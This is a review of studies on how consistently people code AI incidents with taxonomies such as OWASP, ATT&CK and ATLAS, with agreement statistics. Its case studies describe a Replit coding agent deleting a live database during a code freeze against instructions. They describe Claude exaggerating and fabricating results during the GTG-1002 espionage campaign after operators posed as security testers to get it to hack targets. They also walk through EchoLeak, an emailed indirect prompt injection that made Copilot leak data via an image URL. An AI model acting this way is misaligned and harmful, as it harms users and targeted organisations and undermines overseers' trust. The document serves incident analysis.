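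OWASP bases its ranking for language models largely on practitioners' votes. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) tested how well the votes matched recorded incidents. Both help lead the OWASP project, but their analysis isn't an official OWASP publication.

Lambros and Wilson started from 20 candidate entries, which about 29 practitioners had scored for importance. They then collected 7,714 incidents, mostly from public databases of software flaws, and obtained usable labels for 6,639. Three language models each assigned every incident to one of the entries or to none. Because the models made many mistakes, they had a person check samples of the labels and used the error rates to estimate how common each type of incident was. This gave them a second ranking to compare with the practitioners'.

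The weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so agreement could be at chance level or moderate. Only 17 entries could be compared, and most of their positions in the incident ranking were very uncertain.

| Candidate entry | Rank by expert vote | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent Memory Poisoning | 4 | 16 |
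| MCP Tool Interface Exploitation | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Weaponized LLM Abuse | 17 | 8 |

These are the five largest disagreements. Persistent Memory Poisoning means planting false information that an AI system keeps and uses later. MCP is a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software. Lambros and Wilson think both threats are too new to have left many public records. They also suggest that prompt injection ranks low because companies defend against it, so fewer successful attacks become public.

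The experts were asked which risks are important, and a rare attack can be more important than a common one, so they may be right even where their ranking differs from the incident ranking. The incident ranking also has serious problems. The models' labels ranged from 93% correct for some entries to 13% for another. Misinformation's high rank depends heavily on 342 incidents from AIAAIC, and nobody checked the accuracy of the models' labels for those.

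People building a catalogue can learn more from which categories real incidents fill. Experts who list the threats they expect will include some that have hardly happened. Coders then have few examples to learn from, and researchers can't measure agreement on a category that almost never occurs. Experts can also leave out common incidents. In this study, 2,394 of the labelled incidents, more than a third, fitted none of the 20 entries. Many of those involved other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, so they reflect how the incidents were collected more than mistakes in the list, but a general AI incident database would still need categories for them.

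Because ATT&CK requires real-world use of a technique, it avoids most empty categories but adds new categories late. ATLAS's maturity field is a reasonable compromise, since MITRE can list a technique early and coders can see how much evidence there is that anyone has used it.

The kappa of 0.20 compares two orderings of the entries in OWASP's list, so it doesn't measure how well people can code incidents with that list. Measuring that would require comparing two people's labels for the same incidents. Two coders could agree on every incident and still produce a ranking very different from the experts' vote. If they disagreed on many incidents, their differences could cancel out in the totals and give nearly identical rankings.

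### What each scheme can label

The schemes overlap, but none gives a detailed label for how the event happened in all three kinds of case:

| Scheme | Attack on an AI system | Attack using AI | Failure with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK, version 20 | Some, including prompt injection | Yes, but not how autonomously the AI acted | No |
| ATLAS | Yes | Some | No |
| GMF | The system's failure cause, but not the attacker's method | Only if the AI system itself failed | Yes, often only as "potential" |
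| OWASP, language models | Yes, in broad categories | Few | Some, such as Excessive Agency |
| OWASP, agentic applications | Yes, in broad categories | Few | Some, such as Cascading Failures |
| CSET AI Harm Framework | Harm only | Harm only | Harm only |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused it, intent and timing | Who or what caused it, intent and timing | Who or what caused it, intent and timing |
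| MIT domain taxonomy | Area of risk only | Area of risk only | Area of risk only |

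## How consistently have AI incidents been coded so far?

At least six studies have measured how consistently people label AI incidents, but none of the six used ATT&CK or ATLAS techniques as the labels. Their coders decided whether an incident belonged in a collection, filled in a form about it, recorded how organisations responded, or named the technical cause of a failure. The main kappa scores range from 0.56 to 0.89 and depend heavily on how much information coders could find about each incident.

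### Deciding which incidents count

Before anyone labels an incident, someone has to decide whether it is the kind of event being counted. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to track whether a particular harm is becoming more common. The analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk (the subject), what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count (the risk event) and over what period. One of the paper's questions covers conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The analyst counts those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

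A language model then searches an incident database for matches. To check the model, the researchers had people judge a sample of incidents for two questions, one on injuries involving self-driving cars and one on chatbots. Each rater marked the subject and the risk event as a match, not a match or indeterminate. An incident counted as a full match only if both the subject and the risk event matched. The table gives the mean kappa between pairs of human raters.

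| Question | Raters | Subject | Risk event | Full match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Chatbots | 4 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

For both questions, people agreed more about the harm than about the subject. News summaries may partly explain this. The framework's question about cars covers only vehicles in the top three levels of the industry's six-level automation scale, and a journalist may write "self-driving" without giving the level.

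For cars, agreement on full matches is lower than on either part, because a dispute about one part is enough to change the result. For chatbots, it is higher than agreement on the subject, presumably because some disputes did not affect the result. For instance, if one rater chose "indeterminate" and another "not a match", neither answer gives a full match.

Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check, and three or four raters are too few for it to be more than that. The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with people on full matches slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.69 for cars and 0.81 for chatbots). One of its chatbot scores was a perfect 1.0, and the researchers suspect this was because a rater had seen the model's labels.

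Disagreement about what counts as an incident can greatly change a total. In the AI Incident Database, the model found 2 full matches for the chatbot question in 2024 and 12 in 2025. It estimated that the 2024 entries represented two harmful conversations and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries account for almost all of the increase. One concerns OpenAI's figures on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other concerns an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. A rater who excluded those two as statistics rather than incidents would count only a tiny fraction of the total.

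The OECD's monitor has the same problem. A search on the chatbot question produced 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbot risks, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Two people can agree much better on which cases to include when they wrote the criteria themselves. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected cases for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. In each case, something had gone wrong between an AI agent and the people using or encountering it. Two authors independently screened 50 of the 950 candidates against the linked news reports. They either included a case or excluded it for one of three reasons: no real agent was involved, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure arose outside the interaction. Their kappa was 0.85, which means they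 disagreed on only about three cases if the 50 had the same mix of outcomes as the full set.

The kappa of 0.85 covers only the candidates that Wang and colleagues found in their search. When they checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had not selected, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of all those that qualified. The alpha for ATT&CK passages in the study by Della Penna and colleagues is limited in a similar way, because it leaves out passages that only one annotator had marked.

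The databases also collect different events. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in the AIAAIC repository and 16 in the AI Incident Database. Only six were in both, a Jaccard index of 0.20.

The list of 12 failure modes is based on the final collection of 695 incidents. The inclusion score is weak evidence of how well people could choose between the modes, which is a harder task. For example, to tell "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure", a coder needs to know what the user could have done at the time, which news reports often leave out.

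### A form for AI security incidents

Bieringer and colleagues designed a taxonomy for attacks on AI systems that works more like a reporting form than a list of categories. Its roughly 30 fields cover the model, its intended use, the origin of its data and code, the safeguards in place, the attack, the attacker's intent and the resulting harm. The coders filled in the field for the attack using categories from an earlier study, though the researchers would accept any other framework, which would include ATLAS.

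Two authors first tried the form on 16 incidents and then reworded some questions based on what they found. Three authors then used the improved version on five incidents from existing databases. The Jaccard index for each incident was between 0.65 and 0.78, with a mean of 0.71.

A Jaccard index of 0.71 corresponds to an F1 of 0.83, well above the 54% that Lange and colleagues found for lists of ATT&CK techniques. But the form includes some easy fields, such as the incident's date and whether it happened in a physical environment. Agreement on those raises the average even if the coders disagree about the attack, and the attack field has no separate score. The coders had also helped design the form, and the sample was only five incidents.

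The coders disagreed most about harm, although the raters in the monitoring study agreed fairly well about it. Those raters only had to recognise one harm that the question named. The coders had to sort the damage into types such as financial loss, damage to intangible property and violation of civil rights, and one event can cause several of these. Two of the three coders also had much less background in classifying harm than the third. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that coders need guidelines for these fields.

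Coders also disagreed about whether the same problem could affect other AI systems. There is no standard way to assess this yet, so each coder had to make a technical prediction from a short description.

The researchers also had ChatGPT fill in the form for incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its agreement with the human coders was around 0.55. They don't give the model version or test date, but the pilot work they describe ran from about mid-2024 to early 2025. The model was probably from that period, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

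The form doesn't yet cover AI agents or attackers who use AI as a tool, so it leaves out many recent incidents, including some with the least familiar causes.

### Labelling how organisations responded

Popchanovska and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, using their taxonomy of what companies, courts and regulators did after an incident. It has 32 labels, such as Incident Investigation and Court & Law Enforcement Interventions, and a coder can give each incident up to five. Two annotators labelled 300 incidents without seeing each other's choices or those of GPT-5-mini, the language model that had labelled the full dataset.

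The annotators' pooled Jaccard index was 0.66 and their pooled kappa was 0.76. They chose exactly the same set of labels for 81 of the 300 incidents, or 27%.

Much of the two annotators' disagreement came from one assigning more labels than the other. The published counts imply that the first annotator assigned 1,083 labels and the second 1,265, of which 931 matched. That leaves 152 unmatched labels from the first annotator and 334 from the second. Even if each of those 152 was a different choice for an action that the second annotator also labeled, 182 of the second annotator's labels would still have no counterpart.

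The annotators had an easier task than someone labelling incidents directly from news articles. GPT-5-mini had already used one article per incident to list the actions taken in response. The annotators labelled that list, so they couldn't disagree about which article to trust or overlook a sentence in a long one. In a separate check of 375 extracted statements, a second language model rated 87% as faithful to the source. If the extraction distorted or missed an action, both annotators worked from the same mistake, so the mistake wouldn't lower their agreement.

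The instructions listed only the label names and some general rules, without definitions. The researchers had written rules for borderline cases but did not give them to the annotators or the model. The scores might have been higher with those rules.

Agreement varied greatly between labels, as these four examples show:

| Label | Both annotators | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Raw agreement | Kappa |
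|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Impact Management | 10 | 0 | 0 | 290 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Court & Law Enforcement Interventions | 50 | 5 | 3 | 242 | 97.3% | 0.91 |
| Societal Impact Assessment | 20 | 9 | 18 | 253 | 91.0% | 0.55 |
| Conflict of Interest Protections | 1 | 2 | 7 | 290 | 97.0% | 0.17 |

Raw agreement on Conflict of Interest Protections is almost the same as on court interventions. But the first annotator used the conflict label three times and the second used it eight times, and only one incident received it from both. Chance alone would produce 96.4% agreement on a label they used this rarely.

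GPT-5-mini's labels don't show which annotator was right. The model and the first annotator both applied the label to one incident, the model alone applied it to five, the annotator alone applied it to two, and neither applied it to the other 292. Their raw agreement was 97.7%, but kappa was 0.21. The second annotator applied the label to all six incidents the model had marked, and kappa for that pair was 0.85. A researcher who had recruited only one annotator would have concluded either that the model could hardly apply the label or that it applied the label very well, depending on which annotator it was.

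If the first annotator had accepted just two more of the second's choices, the kappa between them would have risen from 0.17 to 0.45.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the annotators agreed perfectly on Environmental Impact Management, which was about as rare. They were also consistent on labels for events that outsiders can see, such as lawsuits, payments (0.89) and withdrawal from a market (0.92). Agreement was lower for labels that depend on an organisation's internal arrangements or the purpose of an action, such as Safety Decision Frameworks (0.58) and Board Structure & Oversight (0.60). Labels for failure causes are more like this second group.

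GPT-5-mini agreed with each annotator (kappas of 0.84 and 0.88) more than the annotators agreed with each other. Popchanovska and colleagues conclude that the model's errors are within the normal range of human disagreement. That is probably right for common labels, but the test is more lenient for rare ones because the researchers chose incidents partly by the labels the model had assigned. An incident that deserved a rare label but didn't get one from the model was less likely to be in the sample.

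### Failures coded from engineers' records

The highest score comes from inside Microsoft. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious faults in a service that runs large language models for customers. They gave each fault one of four root causes:

- infrastructure failures, such as a broken machine
- model configuration failures, such as invalid weights
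- inference engine failures, such as a timeout in the software that runs the model
- operational failures, such as a badly set alert

Two people first labelled about a fifth of the incidents with a draft rulebook, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. To test the labels, the team independently relabelled 31 incidents chosen at random. The kappa between the old and new labels was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00).

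Ranganathan and colleagues reported raw agreement of about 90%, which would be 28 of the 31 incidents. Given how common each cause was in their data, 28 matches would produce a kappa of about 0.83 and 29 matches about 0.89. The score therefore depends on two or three disagreements, and one more would have lowered it by about 0.06.

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) arrived at a longer list of 23 failure modes. They studied 150 failures in systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that writes answers from them. The failures came from open-source projects (97) and companies' internal reports (53). Two researchers coded every incident, and their kappa was 0.84, but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences.

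These scores are probably high in large part because the coders worked from engineers' records. The Microsoft team had monitoring data, logs and written reviews of what went wrong, and checked its entries with engineers. Paul and Nandy accepted only incidents with a documented root cause. In both studies, the coder mostly had to assign a known cause to a category, whereas someone coding a news story often has to work out the cause first.

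Paul and Nandy describe a failure that illustrates the difference. A company's AI system answered questions by searching its documents. A scheduled job changed the model that converted the documents into a searchable form, but not the one that converted users' questions. The search kept returning documents, most of them irrelevant, and the language model used them to write fluent but wrong answers for nine days before a user complained.

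An engineer with the logs would code this as a retrieval failure, because the problem began in the search. A journalist would probably report that a chatbot had made things up. Two careful readers of that story might well both code it as hallucination, which is a generation failure in this taxonomy, so their coding would be reliable but wrong. Such cases are common, since about half of the 150 systems kept passing their automatic health checks while producing bad output.

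Having fewer labels also makes agreement easier, because coders have fewer distinctions to disagree on. At Microsoft, a timeout and a memory leak both count as inference engine failures, so two engineers can disagree about which one occurred and still choose the same label. Their agreement on the four causes doesn't show that they would agree on what to fix.

A tie-breaking rule also helped. When an incident had several causes, the Microsoft coders chose the one that appeared first in the incident summary. Anyone can apply this rule consistently, but it makes the label depend on the order of the sentences. If one engineer began the summary of an outage with the broken machine and another began with the timeout, the coders would label the same outage with different root causes.

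The number of labels may affect agreement less than the records being coded. Paul and Nandy had almost six times as many categories as the Microsoft team and reached a similar score, although an unknown part of it comes from reconciliation. They also cite a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in systems of cooperating AI agents. Its annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 working from traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents did.

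### A registry without an agreement score

Public sources on AI agents rarely contain that much detail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogues 487 events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, including real attacks, accidents and researchers' demonstrations. Each record includes a source and a supporting quotation, but for 390 of the records the sources don't reveal how any safeguards performed.

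One curator made or settled all the initial labels. A second person then reviewed every record but could see those labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement score.

The registry's curator flagged 113 records, or 23% of the registry, as debatable on the AI system's role, and tested how much those records could affect a result. An agent may have acted itself, been the target of an attack, or produced output that a person then acted on.

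Under the original labels, an agent acted in 380 records, and 124 of these (33%) involved real harm to someone. Counting the debatable records as agent actions only if they involved no harm gives the lowest possible share, 27%, and counting them only if they did gives the highest, 42%. Leaving out all the debatable records gives 32%, so the original figure may be about right, but defensible choices could move it by several points in either direction.

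This kind of range can be more useful than a kappa to someone using the data, because it shows how much a disagreement affects a particular conclusion. But it can't replace independent coding, because it includes only the disputes the curator anticipated. A second coder might also have disagreed about some of the other 374 records.

The registry also has technique-like labels. All 451 records within the scope of OWASP's list for agentic applications have at least one code from it, but 175 of them got their codes only from automatic rules applied to other fields. Links to ATLAS techniques are optional. So the registry can help people find similar cases, but it provides no evidence on whether two people would assign the same technique.

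### What the scores can stand in for

None of these studies had people at different organisations independently code the same public incidents with ATLAS techniques. The closest is the test by Bieringer and colleagues, who work at many different organisations. The three coders may therefore have worked at different organisations too, but they had developed the form together and used attack categories other than ATLAS techniques.

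| Study | Who coded | Incidents in the test | Choice of labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | 3 or 4 raters | A sample for each of two questions | Full match or not | Mean kappa 0.56 and 0.68 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 authors | 50 | Include, or one of three reasons to exclude | Kappa 0.85 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 3 authors | 5 | Open answers in a form | Mean Jaccard 0.71 |
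| Popchanovska and colleagues | 2 annotators | 300 | Up to 5 of 32 responses | Jaccard 0.66, kappa 0.76 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 5 engineers, then a second labelling | 31 | One of 4 root causes | Kappa 0.89 |
| Paul and Nandy | 2 researchers | 150 | 23 failure modes | Kappa 0.84 after reconciliation |
| Kumar and colleagues | 1 curator, 1 reviewer who saw the labels | 487 | Several fields, including the AI's role | No score |

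The two studies of engineering failures are a reasonable guide to how consistently a company could code its own incidents if it investigates them properly and keeps its list of causes short. The agreement they found is probably close to the most anyone else could achieve. Even if several companies used the same four root causes, each would write its own incident summaries, so the rule about the first cause mentioned would give different results.

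The response taxonomy is the best available guide for people who code public reports, because it has had the largest test and has a fairly long list of labels. Its kappa of 0.76 suggests that two people can code what visibly happened fairly consistently. Agreement is likely to be lower on failure causes, which are harder to see, and on any task where coders must find the relevant facts themselves.

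Disagreements at different stages also compound. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two organisations' databases share 85% of the incidents that appear in either, and that the organisations choose the same technique for 70% of the shared incidents. Neither figure would look bad on its own, but only about 60% of the incidents in either database would appear in both with the same technique.

The ATT&CK results are a better guide to how consistently people would apply ATLAS than any score for AI incidents, because choosing among ATLAS's 170 or so labels is more like picking an ATT&CK technique than picking one of four root causes. People who don't know each other and code AI attacks from news stories would probably agree less than the ATT&CK annotators, who were mostly close colleagues and worked from detailed technical reports.

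## Which causes of disagreement carry over to AI incidents, and which are new?

The ATT&CK studies suggest how often coders might disagree about AI incidents, and coding real cases by hand shows where. In the first of three cases from 2025, spies used an AI system to attack other organisations. In the second, researchers found a way to attack an AI system. In the third, an AI agent destroyed data with no attacker involved. The published labels come from MITRE and from Kumar and colleagues, and the alternative labels are illustrations made for this reference.

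### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the operation in six phases. The operators chose the targets. Claude then scanned them, exploited flaws, collected credentials, searched databases for valuable information and documented its work. People mainly approved the moves between phases, and Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

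This was an ordinary intrusion in most respects, so ATT&CK applies. As of August 2026, MITRE listed 26 technique labels for the campaign. Many are hard to dispute. For instance, Claude found a flaw in a target's server and used it to get in, which is Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190). Six points leave more room for judgement:

| Anthropic's account | MITRE's label | Illustrative alternative |
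|---|---|---|
| Commands ran on dedicated penetration testing systems | Compromise Infrastructure: Server (T1584.004) | Acquire Infrastructure: Server (T1583.004) |
| Claude created a backdoor user account | Create Account: Local Account (T1136.001) | Create Account (T1136) |
| Operators approved which data to take | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | The tactic Exfiltration, with no technique |
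| Claude used stolen credentials on internal systems | Valid Accounts (T1078) | Valid Accounts and Remote Services (T1021) |
| Claude documented the attack | Generate Content (T1683) | No label |
| Operators posed as staff of security firms | No label | Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) |

In the first three rows, MITRE's label is more specific than Anthropic's wording. Compromising infrastructure means taking over somebody else's servers, but GTG-1002 could equally have rented its own. The backdoor account may have existed on one machine or across a whole network. Anthropic doesn't name the channel the data left through, while MITRE says it left "over Claude". MITRE's labels are reasonable guesses, but a coder who followed CISA's advice not to go beyond the text would choose different ones.

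The disagreement in the fourth row affects the tactic. Anthropic repeatedly uses the term "lateral movement", but none of MITRE's 26 labels belongs to the Lateral Movement tactic. Valid Accounts comes under other tactics. MITRE's caution is defensible because Anthropic doesn't explain exactly how Claude connected to each system. But anyone who used MITRE's labels to count AI-run campaigns with lateral movement would miss this one.

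The last two rows depend on definitions. Generate Content is for material that attackers prepare beforehand, so Claude's notes on an attack already under way may not qualify. In the role-play, the operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, which Anthropic calls the key to getting Claude to take part. MITRE's list predates T1699, which was added in October 2026, so the missing label may not be a deliberate omission. A coder using version 20 could choose T1699, or could object that the operators were Claude's ordinary users and lied to it without injecting anything. Impersonation (T1684.001) is another option if it covers deceiving a machine.

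If a second coder chose the alternatives in the table and accepted everything else on MITRE's list, the two lists would share 22 of 30 distinct labels, a Jaccard index of 0.73. This figure is optimistic because it assumes no other disagreements.

Anthropic has also coded GTG-1002, and the mapping by Guru and colleagues lists 30 techniques for the group. They used version 18 of ATT&CK, which had no T1683, so their list can include at most 25 of MITRE's labels. If both lists count techniques and sub-techniques the same way, the Jaccard index can't exceed 25 / 31, or 0.81, and it could be much lower. Some of the disagreement would come from differences in the available evidence, since Anthropic could read the group's conversations with Claude and MITRE could not.

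### An email that made Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw that let an outsider steal private data by sending a single email with instructions for Copilot. When the employee who received it later asks a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, follows the instructions, and puts private data into the web address of an image. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.

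Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

ATLAS suits this case better than ATT&CK because the target was an AI system. Two careful coders might produce these lists, both illustrative:

| Step | Coder A | Coder B |
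|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends an email for Copilot to retrieve | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) |
| The email gets past a filter for injected prompts | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | No separate label |
| Copilot follows the instructions | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) |
| Copilot collects private data | RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) | LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) |
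| The image request carries the data out | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) |

They share two of seven distinct labels, a Jaccard index of 0.29, although they understand the attack in exactly the same way.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a collection of documents and giving the results to a language model. MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* covers writing content for such a system to find, including emails. *RAG Poisoning* covers getting malicious content into the data that the system searches. An attacker who sends such an email does both. MITRE's description of the first technique refers readers to the second, so MITRE probably expects coders to use them together.

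The labels for collecting the data overlap too. MITRE's *RAG Databases* covers prompting an AI service to retrieve internal documents, while its *LLM Data Leakage* covers prompting a model to reveal sensitive information, including information from connected sources. Copilot did both. The last step is easier to label because MITRE's *LLM Response Rendering* describes almost exactly this image trick.

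If both coders recorded every technique that fits, A would have seven labels and B six of the same seven, and the index would rise to 0.86. Most of their disagreement therefore comes from choosing one label where two apply. They would still disagree only about the filter, because B counts getting past it as part of the prompt injection.

A third coder might add the label *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, because MITRE's description mentions altering the links and citations in a model's answer and EchoLeak puts an unusual link there. But that technique is meant to make an answer look trustworthy, while the link in EchoLeak carries stolen data. The coder has to infer the purpose, as with many ATT&CK techniques.

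Coders could also disagree about whether an incident harmed anyone. Reddy and Gujral's full title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues record it as demonstrated rather than realised because nobody has documented harm to a customer. In an ATLAS case study that PromptRiskDB reproduces, a researcher used a similar image trick on ChatGPT, and the last step has the label User Harm. A coder who followed that example would give EchoLeak a harm label even though it may never have harmed anyone.

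### A deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, reportedly deleted a live database, and no attacker was involved. Kumar and colleagues write that this happened during a code freeze (a period when nobody is supposed to change the software) and after repeated instructions to make no changes.

No ATLAS tactic fits, because they all describe an adversary's goals. The closest is Impact, in which an adversary may destroy data (MITRE, 2026). A coder who overlooked the word "adversary" could choose Impact, or Data Destruction (T1485) from ATT&CK, and the record would then look like sabotage. Two coders who both leave the technique blank agree perfectly, but an engineer learns nothing about the failure from their agreement.

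In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 92 of the 487 records (19%) are safety failures that no adversary triggered.

Two categories in OWASP's list for agentic applications could fit this event, and it is hard to choose between them. Under the registry's rules, Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) applies when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely but stays within its privileges. Rogue Agents (ASI10) applies when an agent behaves harmfully outside its intended role. The Replit agent was evidently technically able to delete the database, which points to ASI02, but the user had forbidden any changes, which points to ASI10. The choice depends on whether "privileges" means what the software allows or what the user permits.

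A record of the agent's permissions would help, but the registry's field for tool access is unknown for all 487 records.

The failure cause is even harder to agree on. One coder might conclude that the model lost track of an instruction. Another might blame the platform for letting an agent write to live data, and a third might blame the use of an instruction instead of a technical lock to enforce the freeze. All three explanations could be true, and each would call for a different fix, possibly by a different company. The coders would easily agree that the harm was the loss of data.

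### ATT&CK's causes, one at a time

The problem of overlapping definitions carries over fully to AI incidents. The two retrieval techniques in ATLAS overlap, as do the two techniques that detection vendors chose for the pkexec flaw. ASI02 and ASI10 overlap in a similar way, so even a list of only ten entries has this problem.

Missing detail also carries over. The report on GTG-1002 is much more detailed than most accounts of AI incidents, but it omits where the servers came from and how the data left. It also names Claude Code without giving the version of the model. The official record of EchoLeak, as reproduced in GCVE, a public database of software flaws, gives the affected version of Copilot only as a dash. Records of ordinary software flaws usually include version numbers, which help analysts decide whether two reports concern the same problem.

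The need to infer intent carries over only in part. When there is an attacker, an AI company can sometimes read the purpose in the prompts, which are better evidence than the traces most ATT&CK coders have. But attackers can lie in their prompts. GTG-1002 described its work as defensive testing, and each task looked legitimate on its own, so a coder who saw only one conversation might well have labelled it as harmless security work.

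When an incident has no attacker, coders have to infer what the system was supposed to do rather than what an adversary wanted. In the Replit case, they must decide what the user had authorised. They may also disagree about whether there was a technical failure. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that the database includes harm from AI systems that worked as designed, such as deepfakes. GMF covers only technical failures, so coders have nothing to record under it in those cases. For GTG-1002, one GMF coder could treat Claude's acceptance of the cover story as a failure of its safeguards, while another could treat the whole campaign as misuse and assign no cause.

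Disagreement over the level of detail depends on the catalogue. ATLAS has sub-techniques, so one coder can choose LLM Prompt Injection and another its indirect form. OWASP's lists have only one level, which removes this kind of disagreement. But coders using any list must still decide how finely to divide the event. Anthropic breaks one database theft into nine steps, from logging in with stolen credentials to writing a summary report. A coder could label each step or treat most of them as one act of collection.

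In AI incidents, one behaviour has several valid labels at least as often. Of the 451 records in the agent registry that are within the scope of OWASP's list, 350 (78%) have more than one OWASP code. The registry also names a main code, which is useful for sorting but forces a choice that two coders could make differently.

Version changes carry over too. Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 in November 2025, when the current version of ATT&CK was 18. That version didn't include Generate Content, so nobody could have used the label until the following April. ATLAS now changes monthly. The AI system itself may also change during an incident, which a crosswalk can't fix. Paeth and colleagues note that a long-running incident can involve several versions of a model, each with different methods, safeguards and possible causes of failure, so two coders using the same catalogue could describe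 different versions of the system.

### News stories instead of logs

Companies often pay specialists to investigate intrusions, and the ATT&CK coders in the earlier studies mostly read the results. Paeth and colleagues had much less information because, as editors of the AI Incident Database, they rely mainly on press reports, legal allegations and public disclosures.

Crashes involving driver-assistance software can be hard to code by cause. One car may brake suddenly on a motorway and another may misread a stop sign, but Paeth and colleagues find that reports often lack the technical details needed to tell such crashes apart. Some journalists and investigators also group many crashes into one story. A coder who reads only that story can record a crash, a manufacturer and an injury, but has to guess the cause.

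The databases' own forms have had similar gaps. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the main fields of the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Neither had a field for the version of the AI application, the severity of the incident or its cause. Optional schemes such as GMF partly fill the gap on causes, but by 2024 only 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database had GMF labels.

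In AI incidents, the attacker's own working notes can also be wrong about what the attack achieved. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results during the espionage campaign and sometimes made them up. Claude reported obtaining credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. It also wrote the campaign's documentation, so an investigator who found only those files might label a credential theft that never happened. Human attackers exaggerate as well, but seldom in their own working notes.

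### Causes that nobody can establish

More disclosure would help in many cases, but not all. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts unavailable to the report's writer from facts that nobody can obtain. A developer may not have kept the relevant logs, or someone may have destroyed them. A customer may have modified the system or given it documents that the developer never saw.

Even with complete logs, it can be unclear whether an AI system caused a harm. Coders must judge whether the harm would have happened if the system had behaved differently, and logs record only what did happen. ATT&CK coders rarely face this question. Once they know that an intruder ran a PowerShell script, they can label it without deciding whether the company would have lost its data anyway.

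Evidence of an AI incident can also be spread across the model's developer, cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications built on the model, so no single organisation sees all of it, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. With EchoLeak, for example, Microsoft could inspect Copilot and its filter, but a customer would know better which files mattered and whether losing them did any damage.

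This division affects the choice of cause as well as the evidence for it. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot that another company built on a third company's model, and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. The model's developer might report that the hospital ignored its usage rules, the chatbot company might report a model error, and the hospital might report a faulty product. Each has an interest in choosing a label that blames someone else. Security vendors have commercial reasons to claim more techniques, but the labels they choose rarely determine whether they are at fault.

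Other harms are uncertain because they depend on social norms, as intangible harm under the CSET scheme often does. People can agree on every fact about a recommendation and still disagree about whether it was discriminatory. Paeth and colleagues report that repeated work on the scheme's definitions, examples and questions reduced the variation between annotators but didn't remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

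### What counts as an incident

Before choosing a label, people have to agree that there is an incident to label. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and "near harm". Paeth and colleagues give the example of Uber's self-driving cars, which ran red lights but avoided a collision through luck or other circumstances. The database has a separate category, called an issue, for harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The OECD counts potential harm as a hazard, not an incident. AIAAIC's definition covers events that cause or potentially cause harm, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Some legal definitions require harm, while others include certain dangerous behaviour before any harm occurs.

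EchoLeak would be a hazard under the OECD's definition and could be an incident under AIAAIC's. An editor at the AI Incident Database would have to decide whether it came close enough to harm to count as an incident rather than an issue. Counts of prompt injection incidents could therefore differ between the three databases even if all their coders agreed on the technique.

The effect on totals can be large. Only 184 of the 487 records in the agent registry (38%) involve realised harm. A strict definition would exclude most of the registry, including nearly all of the 285 records from research demonstrations and responsible disclosures.

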